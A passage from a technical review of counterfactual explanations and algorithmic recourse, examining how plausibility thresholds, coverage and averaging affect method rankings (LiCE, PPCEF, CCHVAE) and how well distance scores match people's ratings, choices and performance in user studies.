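The share also depends on how far the profiles are above the threshold. PPCEF's penalty drops to zero at the median, so its profiles tend to end up just above it. Blobs, an artificial data set with round clusters, allows a rough calculation. Its real records have an average log density of 2.58, which for a round two-dimensional cluster puts the median at about 2.89 and the 60th percentile at about 3.07. PPCEF's profiles average 3.00. If the same profiles were scored against the 60th percentile, PPCEF's share would drop from 100% to at most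 65%, while the share for real records would fall only from 50% to 40%. Running PPCEF again with the higher threshold would presumably bring its share back to 100%.

Even with a fixed threshold, the weight on the penalties affects the ranking. In a separate test on Law, Wielopolski and colleagues varied this weight, $\lambda$, which applies to both penalties. At $\lambda = 10$, every profile was valid and reached the median, and the average L2 distance was 0.18, the same as CEGP's. At $\lambda = 100$, the value they chose for the main comparison, the distance was 0.21, with no gain in the share of profiles that were valid or the share that reached the median. PPCEF's distance may therefore be longer than CEGP's because of the weight rather than the threshold.

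*Unifying Perspectives* (Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues, 2024) uses the lower quartile instead, which about 75% of real records reach, and describes $\delta$ as the user's choice. Its method can explain whole groups of people, but when it explains each person separately, its formula reduces to PPCEF's. With a small neural network, its average L2 distance was shorter than PPCEF's on Blobs (0.39 against 0.47) and longer on HELOC, the home-equity credit data (0.47 against 0.42). If PPCEF ran at its usual median, an exact search with the looser lower-quartile threshold could not have ended up farther away on HELOC. The two methods also used very different penalty weights, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the threshold.

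### Which records set the median

The meaning of "median threshold" depends on which records go into the median. Suppose approved customers vary more than rejected ones, so the median log-likelihood is −5 for approved customers and −3 for rejected ones. If the two groups are equally large and their log-likelihoods are similarly spread, the pooled median is about −4. In the loan example, the approved customers' median leads to profile B, while the pooled median leads to C, which is three times as far away. More than half of the approved customers would fail the pooled threshold.

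The class-specific median seems the better choice, because the suggested profile is supposed to resemble people who were approved. But Artelt and Hammer take the median density of the training records under the target class's mixture without stating whether those records include the other classes. If they do, nearly any profile can pass. With three equally large, well-separated classes, for example, two-thirds of the records lie far from the target cluster, so the median record is one of these and the threshold is very low.

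This might explain why Artelt and Hammer's method failed on Blobs. When Wielopolski and colleagues ran it there, none of the profiles reached the threshold, and the average log density was −3.51, far below the median of about 2.89. This is surprising because a Gaussian mixture should fit round clusters almost perfectly, so a profile that meets the median under the mixture should come close to meeting it under PPCEF's density estimator too. A threshold pooled over all three classes would produce this kind of failure, but so could a software fault.

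LiCE's sum-product network models the class label together with the features, which adds the logarithm of the class's share to every log-likelihood. If a lender approves 20% of applicants, this adds −1.61 for an approved profile and −0.22 for a rejected one. An approved profile therefore scores 1.39 lower than a rejected profile that is equally typical of its class, and a threshold based on all the training records doesn't correct for this difference.

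### LiCE at different thresholds

LiCE provides the clearest test of the threshold, because Němeček and colleagues varied it while keeping the data, the models and the solver the same. LiCE solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d_{\text{MAD}}(x, x') - \alpha\,\ell(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = \text{desired}, \quad \ell(x') \ge \delta,$$

together with the actionability rules. Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood from the sum-product network, and $\alpha$ sets how much a gain in log-likelihood counts against distance. The versions with a median or quartile threshold rely on $\delta$ to enforce plausibility.

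The solver needs linear expressions. Taking logarithms turns the network's multiplications into additions, which are linear, but the logarithm of a weighted sum is not, so LiCE replaces each sum with its largest term. In the earlier example of renters, the two terms were 0.126 and 0.008. The logarithm of their sum is −2.01 and that of the larger term is −2.07, so the estimate is slightly too low. Over the whole network, the average error was 0.09 on GMSC, the data set about borrowers, and 0.53 on Adult. Like Artelt and Hammer's shortcut, this approximation rejects some profiles that meet the threshold but never accepts any that fall below it.

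The solver had a two-minute limit per person. The researchers then took up to ten of the best profiles it had found and kept the most likely one. The table shows average results, with CCHVAE for comparison. Lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) means a more plausible profile. "Relaxed median" means the median or the person's current log-likelihood, whichever is lower.

| Method and threshold | GMSC: NLL | GMSC: distance | GMSC: features changed | Adult: NLL | Adult: distance | Adult: features changed |
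|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIO, no threshold | 27.9 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 17.8 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| LiCE, lower quartile | 27.0 | 5.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| LiCE, relaxed median | 20.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.3 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| LiCE, median | 18.3 | 11.0 | 4.4 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 3.0 |
| CCHVAE | 25.6 | 18.0 | 8.3 | 18.0 | 8.2 | 2.8 |

A log-likelihood threshold that is reasonable for one data set can greatly worsen distance, sparsity and coverage on another. On GMSC, moving the threshold from the lower quartile to the median nearly doubled the distance, from 5.8 to 11.0, and raised the number of changed features from 1.7 to 4.4. Coverage fell from 100% to 60% because the solver ran out of time. On German Credit, the same change raised the distance only from 4.3 to 4.4 and improved the NLL from 39.1 to 29.9.

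The relaxed median depends on where the person starts. Under a plain median, someone with unusual circumstances has to become more typical as well as obtain the desired decision. The relaxed version requires only that they not become more unusual than they already are. Relaxing the threshold shortened the distances somewhat but raised coverage by at most 10 percentage points. Němeček and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may depend less on a person's own likelihood than on differences between the two classes. A pooled threshold could create such a difference because it is easier to meet in one class than the other.

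Another version of LiCE has no threshold and sets the weight $\alpha$ to 0.1. On German Credit, this improved the NLL from MIO's 43.6 to 28.8 at the same distance of 4.4. On Adult, it didn't improve the NLL. A weight needs as much justification as a threshold because it changes which profile is best. In the loan example, the best profile is A if $\alpha$ is below about 0.03, B if it is between 0.03 and 0.27, and C above that.

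Two small differences in the table seem to contradict how a threshold should work. On GMSC, the quartile version is slightly closer than MIO, although a threshold cannot reduce the minimum distance. This happened because the researchers kept the likeliest of up to ten profiles, which need not be the nearest. On Adult, the quartile version's profiles are slightly less plausible on average than MIO's, by 0.6, which could not happen if the solver returned exactly the ten nearest profiles and calculated their likelihoods exactly. Differences of this size are therefore too small to rank methods.

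### A reversal on Adult

On Adult, LiCE with the quartile threshold beats CCHVAE on distance (5.7 against 8.2) but narrowly loses on NLL (18.4 against 18.0). With the median threshold, LiCE loses on distance (9.7 against 8.2) but clearly wins on NLL (12.9 against 18.0). Changing only the threshold therefore changes which method a reader who cares most about distance would choose.

The NLL gap for the quartile version is small enough to call a tie. The distances differ by more, but they are averages over different groups of people. CCHVAE found a valid counterfactual for 67 of the 500 people, the median version for 453, and the quartile version for all 500.

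Němeček and colleagues also compared the methods on the 55 people for whom every method succeeded. For this group, the median version of LiCE has a shorter average distance than CCHVAE, 6.1 against 7.5, and keeps its lead in NLL, 12.5 against 17.3. MIO's average distance is 3.1 for these people and 5.8 for everyone, so they were much easier to help than the rest. CCHVAE's apparent lead over the median version came from averaging over an easier group.

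This comparison does not include the quartile version. By the proof above, its counterfactuals should be no farther from these 55 people than the median version's, apart from the small effect of keeping the most likely of ten profiles. So it would probably beat CCHVAE on distance too.

### How a stricter threshold removes people

The proof about distance applies to each person separately, so it does not cover an average over a group that changes with the threshold. Suppose that at a low threshold five applicants have counterfactuals at a distance of 2 and another five at a distance of 8, so the average is 5. A stricter threshold moves the first five to a distance of 3, and the solver finds no counterfactuals for the other five. The average now includes only the first five and falls to 3, although every applicant is worse off.

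Missing people don't always distort the result this way. On GMSC, 254 people received a valid counterfactual from every method except VAE, a method based on a variational autoencoder. MIO's average distance was 6.2 for these people and 5.9 for everyone, so they were no easier than the rest. The median version's averages were 11.1 and 11.0. The large increase in distance on GMSC is therefore a real effect of the threshold, unlike the median version's loss to CCHVAE on Adult.

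A time-out does not prove that no acceptable profile exists. On GMSC, the median version typically took 122.5 seconds per person, including setup, and the quartile version took 19.3. The solver probably reached the two-minute limit for around half of the people or more, but only 40% got no result. If so, some of the others received a profile that the solver had not proved to be the nearest. With more computing time, coverage could rise above 60%, and some of these people could get nearer profiles.

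### Ranking failures last

A researcher can rank a method last whenever it fails, instead of leaving out the missing cases. Němeček and colleagues did this in their test on artificial data, and readers can work out from the published figures how much of the median version's first place on the largest network came from other methods' failures.

The test ranked nine methods for each person by the true probability of their profiles. The nearest-neighbour version of FACE succeeded for 55.8% of people. For the other 44.2%, it appears that five methods failed together and shared places five to nine, which gives each of them a rank of 7. FACE's average rank over everyone was 4.34, so its average among the people it served was

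$$\frac{4.34 - 0.442 \times 7}{0.558} \approx 2.2.$$

LiCE's average over everyone was 3.21. It cannot have ranked below fourth where only four methods succeeded, so its average among the people FACE served was 2.6 at best. FACE therefore ranked better than LiCE where it worked and lost overall because it often failed. (The calculation assumes that the methods failed for the same people, which the published average rank for VAE supports.)

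MIO benefited even more from the rule. Its profiles had an average true probability of 0.00009, compared with 0.0015 for FACE's, but its average rank of 3.72 was also better than FACE's because it never failed.

Whether this ranking is fair depends on whether a poor answer is better than none. An applicant who spends a year working towards an almost impossible profile might have been better off with no advice. The rule also doesn't always favour LiCE. On GMSC, its median version fails for 40% of people while DiCE and MIO give everyone an answer, so ranking failures last would count against LiCE.

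### Ways to make the comparison fairer

The most direct remedy is to run each method at several thresholds, for example the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of log-likelihood in the target class, and report distance and coverage at each. The results would show where one method overtakes another, as happens with LiCE and CCHVAE on Adult. For methods without a threshold setting, the researcher can generate many profiles per person and keep the nearest one that meets the threshold.

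Varying a threshold can also reveal options that no weight would select. Suppose B's distance were 0.40 instead of 0.19. Under a weighted sum, A would then be best for any $\alpha$ below 0.15 and C for any $\alpha$ above it, so B would never win. A threshold of −5 would still select B. However, varying the threshold takes considerable computing time for a method that already needs about two minutes per person.

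Comparing methods only on the people they all served removes the effect of different groups, but the shared group can be very small because it is limited by the method that served the fewest people. VAE served only six of the 500 people on GMSC, and including it would have left nobody to compare. Comparing two methods at a time keeps more people, but coverage still has to appear next to the result.

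A method no longer passes automatically when its profiles are scored with a different density estimator from the one used in the search. Artelt and Hammer searched with a Gaussian mixture and scored with a kernel density estimator, but both were fitted to the same records, so they may share some errors. Far fewer profiles can pass under a less closely related estimator. With PPCEF's normalizing flow, only 40% of the profiles that Artelt and Hammer's method produced on Law scored above the median.

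Dandl and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by comparing sets of profiles. Each method returns several profiles per person and keeps those that no other profile in the set beats on distance, sparsity and plausibility together. These profiles show the highest likelihood a person can reach within each distance. The median attainment surface shows the levels that at least half of the people reach.

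Suppose three applicants can reach log-likelihoods of −6, −5 and −3 within a distance of 0.2. The surface at that distance is at −5, because two of the three reach it. If the method finds nothing for the third applicant, the surface drops to −6, the highest level that two of the three still reach. A failure therefore lowers the surface, provided that the researcher still counts that person.

Dandl and colleagues calculated these surfaces using the true likelihoods of artificial data. On average, their two methods based on adversarial random forests beat NICE, MOC and a variant of MOC on distance, sparsity and plausibility, with the largest lead in plausibility. But each data set included only ten people, and each method selected its set using its own measure of plausibility, such as reconstruction error for NICE. The rival methods may therefore have discarded profiles that would have scored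 well under the true likelihood.

For real data, the surface would have to use an estimated likelihood, so the estimator's errors would affect it just as they affect a threshold. A method that returns only one profile per person would also have to run at several thresholds to produce a set for comparison.

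## Whether the scores match people's judgements

A score can stand in for people's judgement if it agrees with how good they think an explanation is, how hard they say a change would be, or what changes they manage to make. These three can differ. The loan applicant might find profile A the clearest explanation, say that profile B looks easier to reach, and a year later have reached neither. Researchers rarely check scores against any of the three. Keane and colleagues found in 2021 that only 21% of studies tested their counterfactual method on people, and only 7% used such tests to compare methods.

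### Ratings of explanation quality

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, published in March 2026, reports a study in which 167 people recruited online rated counterfactuals from three data sets. The models predicted whether a mushroom is edible, which of seven obesity levels a person has, and whether a patient has heart disease. The researchers generated counterfactuals with the CEGP method and selected 30 each for mushrooms and obesity and 25 for heart disease. Each participant rated 12 of these 85, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

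Participants answered five questions about each explanation: whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"). The five answers tended to be correlated, so the researchers also averaged them into a combined quality rating. They then compared the ratings with seven scores.

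| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed |
| Proximity | L1 distance from the original input |
| Closeness | Average L1 distance to the five nearest training records |
| Diversity | How independent the changed features are of one another |
| Oracle score | The model's probability for the desired class, multiplied by a second model's |
| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the predicted class |
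| Completeness | How much of the importance of the model's top five features belongs to the changed ones |

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. Its correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

Pooling the data sets hid some stronger correlations, some positive and some negative. In the mushroom data, sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness correlated negatively with ratings such as satisfaction (−0.38 to −0.64). In the obesity data, diversity, trust score and completeness correlated positively with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52). In the heart disease data, no score correlated significantly with any rating.

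The researchers conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes to mushrooms. That follows only if higher numbers mean better ratings, but 1 is the best rating on their scale, and they don't mention reversing it. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, so it is the best-rated quality on the original scale but would be the worst-rated on a reversed one. The averages therefore probably use the original scale. If the correlations do too, people preferred more and larger changes to mushrooms, and higher trust scores went with worse ratings. On either scale, the correlations are inconsistent between data sets.

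The study could also have missed moderate relationships. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per data set, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but a much lower chance of detecting one of 0.3. Raters agreed little, and even their averaged ratings were only modestly reliable, which limits how well any score can match them. If the averages had a reliability of 0.5, for example, a perfect measure of quality would correlate with them at only $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71.

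Benchmarks usually report several scores side by side, so the researchers also tested whether a combination of scores could predict people's ratings. They tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with five types of predictive model, and measured accuracy by $R^2$ on counterfactuals the models had not seen. A perfect prediction has an $R^2$ of 1, and guessing the average rating gives about 0. All five types averaged below 0. Random forests did best, at −0.47, and linear regression averaged −1.25.

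Adding scores often made the predictions worse. In the paper's example, random forests predicted people's satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. The best combination used three scores and reached an $R^2$ of 0.33, and accuracy declined once the models used more than three or four. The paper calls this example representative, but the average $R^2$ in the example was 0.07, well above the random forests' overall average.

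The researchers take the decline as a sign that the scores do not complement one another, but small samples could also explain it. Each heart disease model learned from about 20 counterfactuals and predicted the other five. With seven inputs and 20 examples, a model easily fits chance patterns in the sample, even if all seven inputs are useful. The best of the 127 combinations also did well partly by chance. A larger study might find a combination that works, but for now a long list of scores is no better evidence of perceived quality than a short one.

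### Accepting an explanation and being willing to act

These participants had no reason to act on the explanations, and could not have changed features such as a mushroom's odour. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) used a task closer to a real decision. They recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan, and asked them to imagine applying for one equal to a third of their annual income. Participants gave their own details for 16 features, including education, job position and working hours.

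Two weeks later, each participant received a rejection and five altered profiles. The researchers chose these from a pool of 4,057 people's profiles, taking one of the sparsest, one of the nearest by range-scaled L1 distance and three at random. They excluded changes such as losing a degree. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether each profile was a reasonable explanation for the rejection, and whether they would follow it as a plan to get the loan.

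People's acceptance of an explanation was not significantly related to distance ($p = 0.35$) or to the number of changed features ($p = 1.00$). Their willingness to act on it was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off. The usual scores may therefore help to predict which of two small changes people would be more willing to make, but not which of two large ones.

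Participants' comments suggest why acceptance didn't follow distance. One person, whose explanation changed only their telework, from up to two hours a day to between two and four, wrote "Almost same" and gave it the lowest rating. Another gave the highest rating to a profile with ten changes, including promotion from employee to president, because "The career is too different".

Participants were right to doubt the small changes. The imaginary lender rejected any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, and the researchers had left income out of the profiles, so no change shown to participants could have altered the decision. People might more readily accept a real counterfactual with one small change, because it would be true. The result on acceptance is therefore weaker evidence against distance than it looks. Disbelief could also have made people less willing to act, but they were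 still most willing to make the smallest changes.

### Learning what each person finds difficult

Willingness also varied between individuals. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving each person their own feature weights would predict their choices better. In a pilot, 20 online workers each chose between two ways of getting a rejected loan application approved, for 20 applications. One option was always nearer by range-scaled L1 distance, while the other was nearer under weights that the researchers had chosen to reflect difficulty.

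Participants chose the option with the smaller unweighted distance 63.81% of the time, and the sparser option 69.51% of the time. Choudhury and colleagues treat these figures as evidence against both scores. But they included only pairs on which the weighted and unweighted distances disagreed, so 63.81% is not a measure of how often distance matches people's choices in general. If the two distances agreed on half of all pairs, and people chose the nearer option in 90% of those, the unweighted distance would match about 77% of choices overall. The pilot is stronger evidence against the researchers' own weights, which matched people's choices only about 36% of the time.

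In the main study, 41 people completed two interviews of about an hour each. Each person's weights were calculated from their choices between 25 pairs of options in the first interview. The second interview included 15 new pairs for which ranking the options by those weights gave a different result from ranking them by unweighted distance. Participants chose the option ranked higher by their own weights 80.2% of the time. The rate was at least 70% for 31 people and below 50% for only two.

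Choudhury and colleagues got much worse results in the first interview, where they used a single set of weights, based on the pilot, for every participant. Most participants agreed with those weights on only 40–60% of pairs, roughly what chance would give. Preferences had already differed widely in the pilot. When two pilot participants ranked the features by their preference for changing them, one put the loan amount first and the other put it last.

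People also had limits on how much change they would accept. Interviewers raised the demand in steps, for example from a monthly income of 5,500 to 6,000 and then 6,500, until the participant switched to the alternative or refused both. A model combining these limits with personal weights predicted 84.37% of choices. These results reflect stated preferences about imaginary applications, and the researchers recruited participants partly through student mailing lists.

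The personal weights come from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a series of choices into a strength for each option. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, proposed it for recourse and tested it with simulated answers. In its usual form, the probability that a person finds feature $i$ easier to change than feature $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ easier than } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}, \qquad w_i = -\beta_i,$$

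where $\beta_i$ is how easy feature $i$ is to change and $w_i$ is its weight in the distance.

A weakness of this conversion is that the choices determine only the differences between weights. Suppose an applicant's weights are 3 for income and 1 each for debt and credit history. The model gives an 88% chance that they find debt easier to change than income. The weighted L1 distance is 0.45 for profile A and 0.31 for B, so B is nearer. Adding 5 to every weight changes none of the predicted choices, but the distances become 1.20 for A and 1.26 for B, so A is nearer. The researcher has to set the added constant some other way, such as through a prior assumption about the weights, and should report how.

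### Language models as stand-in labellers

Personal weights require many answers from each person. The encoded Adult data have 51 columns, which form 1,275 pairs, and Choudhury and colleagues needed an interview of about an hour to ask about 25 of them. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) proposes using large language models to supply more labels. The prompt describes what a cost should capture, and the model's output is used in place of a person's judgement.

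Kenny and colleagues propose four measures of whether a cost function meets the minimum requirements for a meaningful distance. In their experiments, methods based on the Bradley–Terry model did best, but only when they used additional labels from language models. Kenny and colleagues recommend this combination in practice.

A cost function can meet minimum requirements without matching effort. Range-scaled L1, for example, behaves well as a distance because it is zero when nothing changes, grows with each change, and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. Yet in the loan example it ranks profile D as the nearest, even though D is unreachable.

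Labels from a language model also cannot reflect details the model has not been given, such as whether an applicant looks after a parent. Without such details, the labels can only describe what is hard for people in general, and the results for shared weights suggest that this may predict an individual's choices poorly. General labels could still be a starting point, to be adjusted using a few answers from the applicant. Even if the labels matched people's answers perfectly, they would reflect how much effort people say a change would take, which may differ from the effort it actually takes.

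### Planning for unknown costs

Another approach accepts that the applicant's costs are unknown and offers several options. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, generate many possible cost functions and look for a set of profiles that contains a cheap option under as many of them as possible. With $M$ possible cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_M$ and a set of profiles $S$, they minimise the expected minimum cost:

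$$\text{EMC}(S) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \min_{x' \in S} C_i(x, x').$$

Each cost function is based on a random draw of which features the person is willing to change and how strongly the person prefers each one. The function then combines two ways of measuring a change. One uses percentiles, as Ustun and colleagues do. The other counts steps, so going from high school to a master's degree is two steps, with a bachelor's degree in between.

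Suppose there are three equally likely sets of weights for the loan applicant.

| Weights for income, debt, history | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 1.20 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 1.20 |

Offering only A has an expected cost of 0.30, and offering only B, 0.38. Offering both reduces it to 0.22, because an applicant who finds income hard to raise can choose B. Offering A and C leaves it at 0.30, because C is never the lowest-cost option. Variety therefore improves the score only when it helps someone, but the formula assumes that people recognise their lowest-cost option and choose it.

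In tests on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, Yadav and colleagues counted simulated users as satisfied if the cost of their best option was below a set limit. Their method satisfied up to 25.89 percentage points more users than strong existing methods. They report that the advantage held when they tried cost distributions that differed from the one used in the search. But the researchers designed all the distributions that the simulated users came from.

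Human annotators playing invented users preferred the method's suggestions 57% of the time and those from Ustun and colleagues' method 25% of the time. This is evidence of what people say they prefer on someone else's behalf. The same objective appears in a later paper, *INSPIRE*.

Asking people questions can narrow the range of possible costs. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) presents a method that learns from a person's choices between pairs of options, then looks for advice that suits all the cost functions still consistent with those choices. The method in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* also allows one action to change the cost of another, which a fixed weight for each feature cannot represent. For example, getting a degree first can make a better-paid job much easier to get.

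### What people manage to do

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, measured how well people played a game. Players fed a pack of imaginary aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. Good combinations made the pack grow, and bad ones made it shrink. After every second round, players saw which choices would have worked better. One group received the closest counterfactuals, and the other only combinations that appeared in the model's training data, which the researchers treated as plausible.

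Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more, but players who received the closest ones ended with larger packs. After excluding 26 players for reasons such as inattention, the researchers analysed 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The average difference over all 12 rounds was not significant ($p = 0.11$), but the gap grew during the game and was large in the last round, at 1.1 standard deviations. The researchers also report a significant gap in round 11, but the printed p-value of 0.012 does not appear to be corrected for testing 12 rounds.

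Players' opinions did not reflect the difference in performance. On average, they rated the explanations' helpfulness at 3.70 in the closest group and 3.64 in the plausible group, and no other survey answer differed significantly either. The study therefore shows that closer counterfactuals improved performance, but not that people preferred them.

The advantage may not carry over to loans, because a combination of feature values may be missing from a lender's data when nobody can have it. Kuhl and colleagues started with data that contained every combination of leaves, then trained the model on a random sample. The combinations missing from the sample were as possible as any others, so restricting the counterfactuals to the sample made them more distant without making them more achievable.

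Later work has not settled whether closeness or plausibility matters more to people. In a companion study, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), Kuhl and colleagues report that the closest counterfactuals helped people compared with giving them no explanation. In the 2026 ratings study, neither distance from the original nor distance to real records correlated noticeably with perceived quality across the three data sets.

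In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) measured both success and speed. Participants played career counsellors to students who had been turned down for an internship, and chose courses for them to take before applying again. The aim was to be accepted in as few semesters as possible. Participants had the course timetable, but the algorithm that produced the explanations did not have it, so the courses it recommended were sometimes a slow route to acceptance.

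The first experiment compared counterfactuals with reason codes, which list the features that counted most in the decision. Both led to similar rates of acceptance. When the timetable conflicted with the advice, however, participants given counterfactuals chose plans that led to later acceptance. Their written answers suggest this was because most of them concentrated on getting accepted, while participants given reason codes more often considered speed as well.

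In another experiment, two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes, but they still led to later acceptance when the timetable conflicted with the advice. Participants liked reason codes least in every experiment, so a benchmark based on preferences would have ranked them last despite their advantage in speed.

Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring success, at least in these tasks. But role play leaves out most of the effort of making a change. Choosing a course for an imaginary student takes a moment, whereas a real student could spend months taking it. None of these studies followed people who acted on recourse in their own lives, so they cannot show whether stated willingness predicts what people do, such as whether someone who says they would work two more hours a day would keep it up.

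A lender could test this by randomly assigning each rejected applicant one of several distance measures and showing them the nearest achievable profile under that measure. It would record who tried to follow the advice, how much time and money they spent, and who got a loan within a year. The analysis would have to include everyone who received advice, because those who followed it are likely to be those who found it easiest.
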